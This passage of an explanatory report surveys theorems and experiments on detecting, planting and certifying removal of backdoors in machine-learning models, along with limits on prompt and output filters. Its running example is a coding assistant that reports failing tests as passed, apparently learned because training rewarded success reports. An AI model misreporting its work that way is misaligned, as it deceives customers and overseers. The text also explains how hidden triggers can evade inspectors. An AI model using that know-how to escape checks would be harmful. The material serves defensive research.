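The defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which measures how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if the repository has more than *t* tests" have a VC dimension of 1. A repository with ten tests can get either answer, depending on *t*. But no *t* gives 1 to a repository with ten tests and 0 to one with twenty.

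If the defender has unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) × ε)).

The symbol Θ means that the loss of confidence lies between two fixed multiples of VC(*F*) × ε once the VC dimension is large. The theorem doesn't give those multiples.

If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor may change the model's output on one input in a million, their product is 0.001. The confidence would then be 99.9% if the constant were 1 and 99% if it were 10. The steps of the proof imply a constant of at most about 15, so the confidence is at least about 98.5%.

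Now suppose the VC dimension is 10 billion and the backdoor may change one input in a hundred million, the same rate as the file-name backdoor in the earlier example. The product is 100, so the formula gives ½ unless the constant is smaller than 0.005. The reasoning behind the theorem gives the same result without the constant. The attacker takes 10 billion inputs to which the class can give any combination of answers, assigns the answers at random, and later reverses the answer on the trigger. This changes only one input in 10 billion, and the answers look just as random afterward, so the defender can do no better than flip a coin.

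#### The voting defense

In the favorable case, the defender wins by learning what a normal function would answer. With ε at one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 random examples of the given function's behavior. The chance that a round includes any input the backdoor changed is at most about a fifth. A learning algorithm uses these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input. With a VC dimension of 1,000, its error rate is at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%, if the backdoor changed none of the examples. The defender repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the model's answer.

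The defense works because a backdoor that changes a function's output on very few inputs barely affects a random sample. A function learned from the sample resembles the original function, so it disagrees with the backdoored one on the trigger.

In the general theorem, the learning algorithm takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defense can be efficient if the class can be learned efficiently and ε is small enough. Reading a function's structure is sometimes faster than learning the function. A decision tree, for example, checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. On uniformly random inputs, a leaf 30 checks deep receives about one input in a billion, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million ends up that deep. A rare trigger usually ends up in a deep leaf, so the defender only needs to look at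 the depth of the leaf an input reaches.

Detecting backdoors is much harder for general programs. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which one it started from. If such obfuscators and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing for the class of all reasonably small circuits, even when the backdoor changes only one input and the defender is given that input. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed, so the only obstacle is the amount of computation required.

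#### Removing an old backdoor or planting a new one

The order of moves in the game matters. Suppose there are 1,024 possible file names, each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one of them, and the attacker can see the trigger before choosing the original function. If the randomly drawn trigger is name 17, the attacker declares that the original function answered 1 on 17 and supplies a backdoored function that answers 1 on another random name, say 805. This meets the conditions because the two functions disagree on only two names, one of which is the trigger.

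The defender cannot do better than guessing, even though the VC dimension of this class is only 1. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a function that fires on one random name, along with a second random name. The function does not fire on the second name, except in a rare coincidence that the attacker can also imitate.

The attacker has in effect removed an existing backdoor at name 17. To the defender, this looks identical to a case in which nothing ever happened at 17. Whether a difference between two functions counts as planting or removing a backdoor depends on which function came first, and the final weights may not show that. Christiano and colleagues avoid the problem by making the attacker commit to the original function before the trigger is chosen at random. The coding company doesn't have this problem, because reporting a failed test as passed is wrong whichever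 version of the assistant came first.

#### A run-time check does not certify the model

The defender wins this game by judging one input correctly when it arrives. The company still wouldn't know before release whether the assistant has a trigger, and a clean verdict on one session is no evidence about the next repository. The random trigger also favors the defender, since a real attacker can choose a trigger that suits the attack.

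The voting defense could still block dangerous sessions if used as a monitor. In the favorable example, its proof limits false alarms to about 1% of clean inputs, so a million clean sessions could produce as many as 10,000 false alarms. The company would also need a class of models simple enough for the defense to work, and large language models probably aren't simple enough.

A monitor that lacks access to the weights faces further limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The model has time to open a puzzle that the filter can't open in its shorter running time.

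Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, even those that run for longer than the model, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognize. That difficulty does not arise for a script that compares the assistant's report with an intact test log. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone cannot ensure safety, but the white-box theorems show that access to the model's internals is not always enough either.

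### Backdoors that enter through training data

In the cryptographic constructions, the attacker chooses the function, modifies it directly or supplies the random numbers. An attacker who only slips bad examples into the company's training data has much less control over the model. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limits what the attacker can hide.

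Kaneko uses "verifier" to mean the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. In the attacks the proof covers, the verifier influences training only through labels. The attacker collects inputs, labels each one as a trigger or not, and pairs the triggers with the bad response. Training then has to produce a model that follows the rule on new inputs.

But a training procedure that does this is also a method for learning the rule. Suppose the attacker uses 10,000 labeled examples and obtains a model that fires on 95% of new triggers and 3% of other inputs. A defender with another 10,000 labeled examples from the same distribution can train a copy the same way and use it to identify triggers with the same expected error rates. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training fails too. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can influence the weights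 only through the labels. The argument extends to poisoned preference data, in which the attacker's examples affect which of two answers training rewards.

#### What the experiments found

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the answer depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The defender trained a copy of the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger. These are the ranges across the four models with 10,000 trigger examples:

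| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs | Attacker's accuracy on training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

Chance is 50%. Under the hard rule, the models memorized most of their training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new ones. The problem is hard for gradient descent, but with only 16 numbers it is far too small to be cryptographically secure, so the result is evidence about ordinary fine-tuning and not about every possible learning method.

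A second experiment used triggers that required between one and ten specific strings to appear together. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to bring their error down to 5%. For every number of strings, their typical requirements were either the same sample size or neighboring sizes among the six. A third experiment tested three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The attacker's average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

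#### Where the trigger examples come from

The defender in the proof starts with labeled examples of the trigger, but the coding company has none, which is why it cannot tell whether removal succeeded. If it had a representative collection of triggering repositories, it could check by running the assistant on them and reading the reports. Kaneko states that the theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, and that detecting a backdoor, provoking it once and removing it are separate tasks.

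In part of the second experiment, Kaneko tried to fill this gap by running an existing search method called Piccolo on the backdoored model to propose likely triggers, then labeling inputs by whether the model gave the bad response. For one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about one step more data, and for ten strings, most runs failed to reach the target with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact phrase that the backdoor produced, which many auditors would not know.

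A trigger can be easy to learn from examples and still very hard to find without them. If the trigger is one file name of 20 lowercase letters, a few labeled sessions may be enough to identify it, but an inspector without them would have about 2 × 10²⁸ names to try. The inspector may be able to extract the name from the weights, but Kaneko's theorem does not guarantee this.

### Could ordinary training hide a misbehavior this well?

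Kaneko's theorem shows that an attacker who can only poison labels cannot plant a rule that is both reliable on new triggers and infeasible to reconstruct from examples. It does not rule out other attacks, such as tampering with the weights or the random numbers, or optimizing the training inputs against a secret key. It also does not cover models that consult an outside program to recognize a trigger, which matters for coding assistants because they run programs.

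The company's original problem was probably not an attack. The assistant may have learned to misreport tests because training rewarded reports of success. Kaneko's theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, since nobody chose a trigger rule in advance and labeled examples with it. Whatever rule the model follows may depend on its random starting weights or on which false reports the company's detectors missed.

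Still, the hard-rule experiment gives some reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce cryptographic hiding by accident. Gradient descent failed to learn a rule of that general type even from thousands of correctly labeled examples. It seems less likely to learn one when nothing in the data indicates it. Every cryptographic backdoor that Kaneko surveys was designed by someone who could alter the model more directly than through labels.

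The threat is therefore greatest when the company does not control where its model came from, because a stranger whose weights it downloads and fine-tunes could have put a cryptographic backdoor in them. If the company trained the assistant itself with random numbers it trusts, a missed misbehavior is more plausibly due to accidental pockets, rare triggers or recognition of tests, none of which needs cryptography. An inspector may also fail because several accounts of a network's mechanism fit the same evidence.

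### The assumptions after the discoveries of late 2026

The theorems rest on quite different foundations:

| Result | Assumption about computation |
|---|---|
| Black-box backdoors in any model (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One-way functions exist |
| White-box backdoors, Random Fourier Features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Worst-case problems on general lattices are hard |
| White-box backdoors, random ρ networks (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Detecting a planted clique is hard |
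| VC-dimension bound (Christiano and colleagues) | None |
| No efficient defense for general circuits (Christiano and colleagues) | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist |
| Limits on fast prompt filters and on output filters (Ball and colleagues) | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Limits on all efficient prompt filters, for models that cooperate with an attacker (Ball and colleagues) | One-way functions or public-key encryption exist |
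| Installing a rule through labels amounts to learning it (Kaneko) | None, but the defender needs labeled trigger examples |

If one of these assumptions turned out to be false, the proof that relies on it would no longer show that detection is infeasible. That alone would not let inspectors certify that a misbehavior was removed, because they would still have to rule out every other way of hiding it.

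In late 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. None of the theorems in the table assumes it. They generally require that a problem can't be solved in polynomial time, and an algorithm that is faster than exponential can still be much too slow. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to work out what the refutation could mean for a family of lattice-related problems. The exponent in the running time falls from about *N* to about *N*/√log *N*. For *N* = 65,536, ignoring constants, the number of steps falls from 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ to 2¹⁶³⁸⁴. Smart does not present this as a practical attack.

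The planted clique assumption is only that no polynomial-time method solves the problem. Searching through all groups of about log *n* people already solves it in roughly *n*^(log *n*) steps, which is far below exponential, so the refutation alone doesn't contradict the assumption. It also doesn't disprove the existence of one-way functions, since a single suitable function is enough. A proof that P = NP would rule them out, but whether P = NP remains open.

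#### The lattice papers

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal version of its Claude model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. The attack concerns structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these lattices have extra algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient. The white-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on general lattices, which need not have those properties.

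The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the findings before release. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the attack's running time at *n*^O(log *n*) when the lattice's rank, one measure of its complexity, stays fixed. Against the smallest current encryption standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards the results as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems built on them are secure. So the papers, if anything, slightly strengthen the case for the lattice assumption behind the white-box backdoor.

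#### The undisclosed weaknesses

Five days later, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

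Those standards include a public-key method, so the filter theorem that assumes public-key encryption still has a credible basis. The time-lock puzzle that Ball and colleagues describe relies on a different problem, repeated squaring modulo the product of two large primes. The statement does not cover that problem, planted clique, or the several assumptions behind the known obfuscators, so it is not evidence that any of them has failed.

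## Proofs that removal can be certified, and what they cost

The impossibility proofs don't rule out proving that a particular network has lost a particular skill. They show that a finite black-box test cannot certify removal over a continuous region, and that some attackers can plant backdoors that no efficient inspector will find. Uddin and colleagues proved removal for several small networks, using the weights and an exact definition of each skill. How far the approach extends depends mainly on whether developers can supply such a definition and on how fast the computation grows.

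### How a solver certifies an edit

A solver is a program that determines whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once. Uddin and colleagues give it the edited network, with every weight written as an exact fraction, and the limits of the region *R*. They then add the opposite of what they hope to prove, that some input in *R* makes the output for skill A positive. If the solver shows that these conditions cannot all hold, the skill is gone from the whole region.

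The tent-shaped network from the earlier example is small enough to solve by hand. Its three units switch on at *x* = 0.51, 0.55 and 0.59, which leaves four cases. Within each case the output is a straight line, so algebra can determine whether it exceeds zero. When only the first unit is on, the output is 100(*x* − 0.51) − 2, which is positive once *x* passes 0.53. The solver might return *x* = 0.54, where the output is 1, which shows that the misbehavior was not removed.

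Now let the tent rise by 30 per unit of *x* instead of 100:

| Units switched on | Range of *x* | Output | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.51 | −2 | −2 |
| First | 0.51 to 0.55 | 30(*x* − 0.51) − 2 | −0.8 |
| First and second | 0.55 to 0.59 | 30(0.59 − *x*) − 2 | −0.8 |
| All three | 0.59 to 1 | −2 | −2 |

No case allows a positive output, so four short calculations prove that the skill is absent at every point between 0 and 1.

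For networks built from units like these, the method is sound and complete, meaning that given enough time, it either proves the claim or finds a counterexample. But 50 units can be on or off in up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Solvers can often rule out many combinations at once, but not always, and if the solver runs out of time, the company has no certificate.

Once a claim holds on *R*, the solver can check it again on *R* widened by a distance ε in every direction. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the claim still holds. With a maximum of 1 and a precision of 0.001, repeatedly halving the search interval finds this radius in at most 12 runs of the solver. Certified regions can also be combined, so a company could certify repositories in one programming language and add a second language later without repeating the first proof.

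### Bound propagation

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use exponentials and divisions that this kind of solver cannot encode exactly. For these networks, Uddin and colleagues use bound propagation, which starts with the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, limits that the intermediate values cannot exceed. If the final upper limit is zero or less, the skill is gone.

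The crudest form of the method fails on the harmless tent in the table. For *x* between 0 and 1, the first unit's value is at most 0.49 and the third's is at most 0.41. The second unit lowers the output, so the upper limit counts it as zero. The limit is therefore 30 × (0.49 + 0.41) − 2 = 25, although the output never exceeds −0.8. The limit is too high because the calculation treats the three units as if they could vary independently, but all three depend on the same *x*.

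This looseness makes bound propagation incomplete, although it remains sound. Cutting the interval into 100 equal pieces solves the problem here, because the highest limit on any piece is −0.5. But with ten inputs, cutting each range into 100 pieces would produce 10²⁰ boxes. CROWN, the version that Uddin and colleagues use, replaces fixed ranges with sloping straight-line limits, which are usually tighter.

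### The certified edits of October 2026

Uddin and colleagues gave each network two skills, removed one and proved that the other survived. A typical skill was to detect whether a sequence contains more opening than closing quotation marks. These are four of their networks:

| Network | Method | Numbers allowed to vary | Certified radius for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 16 hidden units | Exact solver | 2 | At least 0.6 |
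| Transformer for addition modulo 5, 8 wide | Exact solver | 40 | At least 0.05 |
| Simplified transformer, 8 wide | Exact solver | 48 | 0.0156 |
| Standard transformer, 64 wide, 2 layers | Bound propagation | 448 | 0.0091 |

The width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, which is a word or part of a word. A token's initial list of numbers is its embedding, and the certificates for transformers cover small shifts in these numbers. In the standard transformer, the edit reduced accuracy on the first skill to chance and left the second at 100%. The proof covers shifts in 448 dimensions, about nine times as many as the exact solver could handle.

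A successful attack puts an upper limit on the true radius. For removal in the standard transformer, the certified radius was 0.0091 and the attack first brought the skill back at 0.03, so the true radius lies between them. The two claims about the surviving skill had certified radii of 0.0079 and 0.0098, while attacks succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1. Uddin and colleagues attribute such wide gaps to loose limits in the proof, not to fragile edits. On a toy network where both bound propagation and the solver worked, they gave exactly the same radius.

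The exact solver could handle only very small transformers. With a limit of 300 seconds per query, it took 230 seconds on a transformer 8 numbers wide with one attention head, six tokens and a shift of 0.005. The same query timed out at a width of 12. At a width of 16, with two heads and eight tokens, the solver timed out even with no shift. These queries were already simplified by allowing any weighted mixture of tokens in place of each token. The mixtures include every real sequence, so a proof that covers all of them also holds for real sequences. Queries restricted to real tokens timed out at every size.

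A certified ball around one prompt also contains no other prompt, because the smallest possible swap of one token for another moved the standard transformer's embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius. Customers of the coding company type different words and never add tiny shifts to an embedding, so coverage of token sequences matters far more to them than the radius. The exact proofs do cover every token sequence that the simplified transformer accepts.

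#### Comparing ways to edit

The same proofs can compare different kinds of edit. Steering adds fixed amounts to a network's internal values to push it away from a behavior, and developers might expect a stronger push to be safer. Uddin and colleagues construct a counterexample with three units whose values are 1, 2 and 3. The output for the skill is 4 times the first, minus 4 times the second, plus 2 times the third, minus 1. Steering with strength *s* subtracts *s* from each unit, and negative results become zero:

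| Strength *s* | Unit values | Output | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | Present |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | −1 | Removed |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | Present |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | −1 | Removed |

At strength 2, the push has turned off the unit that was suppressing the skill. In the trained networks, a common steering method also weakened the skill that was meant to be preserved. On one toy network, that skill's certified radius fell from 0.0996 to 0.0656 at strength 16, while switching off the right units left it unchanged. On the simplified transformer, no steering strength both removed the targeted skill and preserved the other.

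### Removing a behavior and ignoring its cause

Uddin and colleagues measure how strongly an edited network still responds to the input that used to trigger the skill. They put two copies of the network into one solver query and give them inputs that differ only in the forbidden part. The solver searches for a pair of such inputs whose outputs differ by more than some amount κ. The certified influence is the smallest κ for which the solver can prove that no such pair exists.

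On the simplified transformer, the certified influence was exactly zero, so the output did not depend on the quotation marks. This held over a larger radius than removal did. In the tangled toy network described earlier, the influence was still 10 after certified removal. An output that ranged from −12 to −2 would fit both results, because it is never positive but varies by 10.

Zero influence doesn't imply removal either. If the coding assistant reported success regardless of the test log, the log would have zero influence on its report, and the assistant would misreport every failing test. An honest assistant has to respond to the log. Proving zero influence would be useful for a file name that works as a trigger, since the assistant should ignore it, but the company would first have to know which part of the input to name in the query.

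### A definition that a computer can apply

Counting quotation marks and adding modulo 5 both come with the computable rule that these certificates require, but many real harms do not.

The coding company is better placed than most to define misbehavior exactly. It could make the assistant fill in a field marked "all tests passed: yes or no" and define misbehavior as a "yes" when the log shows a failure. But that definition doesn't cover what the assistant writes outside the field. The sentence "everything should work now" may mislead a customer as badly as a false "yes", and a certificate about the field would not rule it out.

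The region needs an exact description too. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that verification is practical only if a compact rule, such as a grammar, describes the inputs. If the region is all prompts up to a certain length, its size grows exponentially with that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and in the worst case a sound black-box verifier has to try them all.

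### What NP-completeness rules out

A faster computer or a better solver would extend these limits, but complexity theory gives reason to expect that hard cases will remain. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of networks built from the units ρ is NP-complete. Verifying here means deciding whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves this problem for every such network in time that grows polynomially with the network's size.

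An input that triggers the skill is a short proof that the skill survives, because anyone can run the network on it. Proving removal requires showing that no such input exists. If another widely held conjecture (NP ≠ co-NP) is true, every method of proof will need extremely long proofs for some true claims of removal.

Making the network narrow does not avoid the problem. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that verification is NP-complete even with at most four units per layer. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that it remains at least as hard with a single input and a single output. One number can hold many bits, which later layers can unpack.

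None of this shows that any particular network is hard to verify. The proof for the tent took four lines, and most of the networks a company trains could have fast proofs even though the general problem is NP-complete. Engineers can also use methods that sometimes fail to reach an answer, such as bound propagation, or design networks to be easy to verify.

It no longer implies exponential time either, because that inference relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has been refuted. But the algorithms that refuted it, such as the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), make no practical difference yet. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

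Some related questions are harder still:

- **Zero influence.** Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that certifying it is as hard as certifying removal.
- **An unknown trigger.** The auditor has to determine whether some pattern, drawn from a finite set of values, makes the network misbehave on every input that contains it. Wurm proves that this is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. Unless that hierarchy collapses, no polynomial number of ordinary certification queries can settle it.
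- **A range of weights.** If the weights may vary within small limits, verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. This is true even of networks that only add and multiply by weights, which are otherwise easy to verify. A company that wanted one certificate to cover all of its customers' fine-tuned versions would face a problem of this kind.

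### What undecidability rules out

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a "universal alignment verifier" as an algorithm that takes any program and decides whether the function that program computes has some chosen property. If some functions have the property and others lack it, Rice's theorem shows that this problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm solves every case, however long it runs.

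Undecidability means that no verifier can give the correct answer for every program. Proofs about individual programs are still possible. For example, a program that always prints "a test failed" never reports false success, and anyone can prove this from its single line of code. Verifiers are also possible if they cover only one class of programs or sometimes answer "don't know".

Bournez and colleagues show how the difficulty grows when a network runs repeatedly on its own output. They again need only four units per layer:

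| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A limit written as one mark per step | NP-complete |
| A limit written in binary digits | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

The notation matters because complexity theory measures time against the length of the question. A limit of one million steps takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so with binary the number of steps can be exponential in the length of the question. NEXP-complete problems provably cannot be solved in polynomial time in general, whether or not P equals NP.

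A coding assistant also works in a loop, reading a file, running a test and deciding what to do next. If the company stops every session after 500 steps, the undecidability result in the third row no longer applies. The proof of that result also stores unlimited data in the digits of one number, which real hardware cannot do. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) similarly finds that whether some input makes a transformer encoder give a certain answer is undecidable in the idealized setting but decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, though deciding it can still take exponential time or worse.

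For a deployed assistant with limited memory and sessions of limited length, undecidability is therefore not the real obstacle. The number of cases is.

### The largest certified networks

The most scalable method builds the guarantee into the network from the start. In the earlier example with eleven test points, the tests were sufficient if the output could never rise by more than 30 per unit of *x*, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. If the constant is *K* and the output at some input is −2, the output stays at or below zero within a distance of 2/*K* of that input, or about 0.067 when *K* is 30. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a certificate requires a single run of the network.

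The hard part is keeping *K* small without making the network useless. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid limit for the whole, but ten layers with a limit of 2 each already give 1,024. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, hold every layer to a limit of 1 and scale the design to image classifiers with one and two billion parameters. These are the results for the larger one on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs:

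| Certified distance | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate version for each distance, and the stronger guarantee lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. Still, certificates exist for models the size of a small language model. They guarantee that small changes to a particular image leave its label unchanged, which is a much weaker guarantee than that a skill has been removed from a whole region of inputs.

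Extending the method to language models is difficult because of attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. Hu and colleagues left attention out because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a global Lipschitz limit makes attention too diffuse to pick out the one token that matters, so the model becomes less capable and the certificate is still weak.

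Attention is also hard for bound propagation because its softmax step turns scores into weights that add up to 1, so every weight depends on every score. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found the tightest possible limit that can be derived from separate ranges for the scores. On a simple task with handwritten digits, this raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8%. But in tests on artificial attention problems, the certified share fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more, and a coding assistant's prompts run to thousands of tokens. Some of the claims that weren't certified may have been false, since attacks also came closer to succeeding as the sequences grew.

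Agarwal and colleagues suggest replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that moves between a finite number of states, with well-developed tools for verifying it. Their construction starts from a one-layer transformer and needs a table of its outputs on joined pairs of short strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries even if each string had at most two tokens. They also describe a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as an automaton's. If the permitted difference were 0.01 on their scale, the model could misreport a test in up to 0.5% of its outputs even if the automaton provably never did.

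### Removal without detection

All these certificates rely on examining the network for a surviving skill. Two of the cryptographers who proved that backdoors can be undetectable later helped develop a different approach, which aims to remove backdoors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

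Their introductory example is a program *P* that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo *n*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. The program gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses *P* to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses *P* again to add those two answers. The *u* cancels out, so the final result is *x* + *y* if all three answers are correct.

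Take *n* = 1,000 and suppose that *P* gives the wrong answer to 370 + 850, which should be 220. With *u* = 500, the three steps are:

1. 370 + 500 = 870
2. 850 − 500 = 350
3. 870 + 350 = 1,220, which leaves 220

The user never asks *P* the question it gets wrong, and does not learn where its errors are. All three steps are correct with probability at least 0.85³, or about 61%. If *n* is large and the user repeats the process with fresh values of *u*, the majority answer is wrong about 1% of the time after 101 runs and about once in 2,000 after 201.

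This simple version works only because the errors are scattered. An attacker could instead corrupt every addition whose correct answer is 220, which affects only 0.1% of all additions modulo 1,000. The third step always uses one of these additions, so every run would fail. The paper's theorems therefore use queries that each look like a random draw from the ordinary inputs when taken alone. An attacker cannot corrupt many ordinary inputs without visibly reducing the model's accuracy.

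#### The local guarantee

A local defense corrects the answer to one input at a time. In the basic theorem, the true answers lie close to a linear function of *n* numbers, and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To correct the answer at an input *x*\*, which the attacker may have chosen, the defender draws two random points that lie on a line with *x*\* and extrapolates from the model's answers at those points. If the answers are 13 at distance 1 from *x*\* and 16 at distance 2 on the same side, the estimate at *x*\* is 10. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates.

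Extending a line magnifies errors. In many dimensions, the random points tend to lie close together and far from *x*\*. If they are at distances of 0.99 and 1 from *x*\*, an error of 0.001 in each answer can become an error of about 0.2 at *x*\*. The theorem therefore requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs to guarantee an error of at most δ on every input, with only a negligible chance of failure. With 100 numbers per input (*n* = 100) and δ = 1, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs.

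In return, the defender needs no new labeled data, and the number of queries does not grow with *n*. If the noise in the true answers is harmless, a second version magnifies errors much less and prevents an attacker from pushing the average answer in a chosen direction. A third version handles polynomials, but its error grows rapidly with their degree.

#### The global guarantee

A global defense produces an entire clean model and applies to evenly distributed yes-or-no inputs. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The theorem assumes that the true labels are close to a function, such as a shallow decision tree, whose nonzero weights all have at least some minimum size.

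An accurate model must then give substantial weight to the same parities, whatever an attacker has done to a few inputs. The defender queries the model to find these parities, then estimates their weights from fresh labeled data. The resulting model is statistically almost identical to one the attacker never touched.

#### What the defender has to assume

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labels follow one of these simple patterns and that the attacker can't control them. If the pattern is wrong, the guarantee fails. The guarantee requires no security assumption about the suspicious model. The model has to be accurate on average, but the defender can check that with a modest random sample.

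The guarantee is also relative to a clean model, which can be wrong on some inputs, so the repaired model can be wrong too. This makes the approach a poor fit for the coding company's original problem. If honest training on honest data produces an assistant that misreports tests, a defense that restores the result of honest training will restore the misreporting too.

### Could this work for language models?

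Self-correction needs a known rule that connects the answer to one question with the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Addition has such a rule, but nobody knows of one that would let the company infer from an assistant's reports on unrelated repositories whether the tests passed in a given repository. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real models.

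Asking the same question in ten wordings and taking a vote is much weaker, though it looks similar. It resembles randomized smoothing, a defense that averages a model's answers over slightly altered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this defense fails against backdoors because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to an input and all similar inputs without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. If the trigger is a file in the repository, it is present for all ten wordings.

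For test results, it is simpler for the company to delete whatever the assistant writes about them and have a script insert the outcome from the log. This prevents false reports of test results without anyone having to find their cause, and the guarantee depends on the script and the log instead of on billions of weights. The guarantee fails if the assistant can alter the tests or the log. The method also works only because a short program can compute the true answer, which is rarely possible for the assistant's broader claims about its work.

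## Studies of whether internal mechanisms can be uniquely identified

The last of the company's five detectors is the specialists' audit. If the specialists found and disabled the part of the network that produced the false reports, the company might expect the false reports to stop everywhere, including in untested repositories. That would be better evidence than any number of clean sessions, and it wouldn't require searching every possible input.

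This hope depends on identifiability, meaning that the available evidence fits only one account of the mechanism. If it fits several, the auditors may have found one way the network produces false reports and missed another. They may also have misunderstood what the part they found does.

Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that reproduces a behavior when everything else is switched off. To find circuits, they switch off (ablate) parts and measure what changes. They may set a part's output to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, and these methods can give different results.

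A circuit shows where a computation happens. To work out what the computation is, researchers can propose an algorithm and look for a causal alignment between it and the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an alignment as a rule that assigns each variable in the algorithm to a set of neurons and translates those neurons' values into the variable's values. Suppose the auditors think the assistant computes a variable "a test failed" and bases its report on it. They run a session with a failing test, but overwrite the assigned neurons with their values from a session where every test passed. If the report changes as the algorithm predicts, and the same holds for every such swap, the alignment is perfect.

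### Thousands of explanations for one small network

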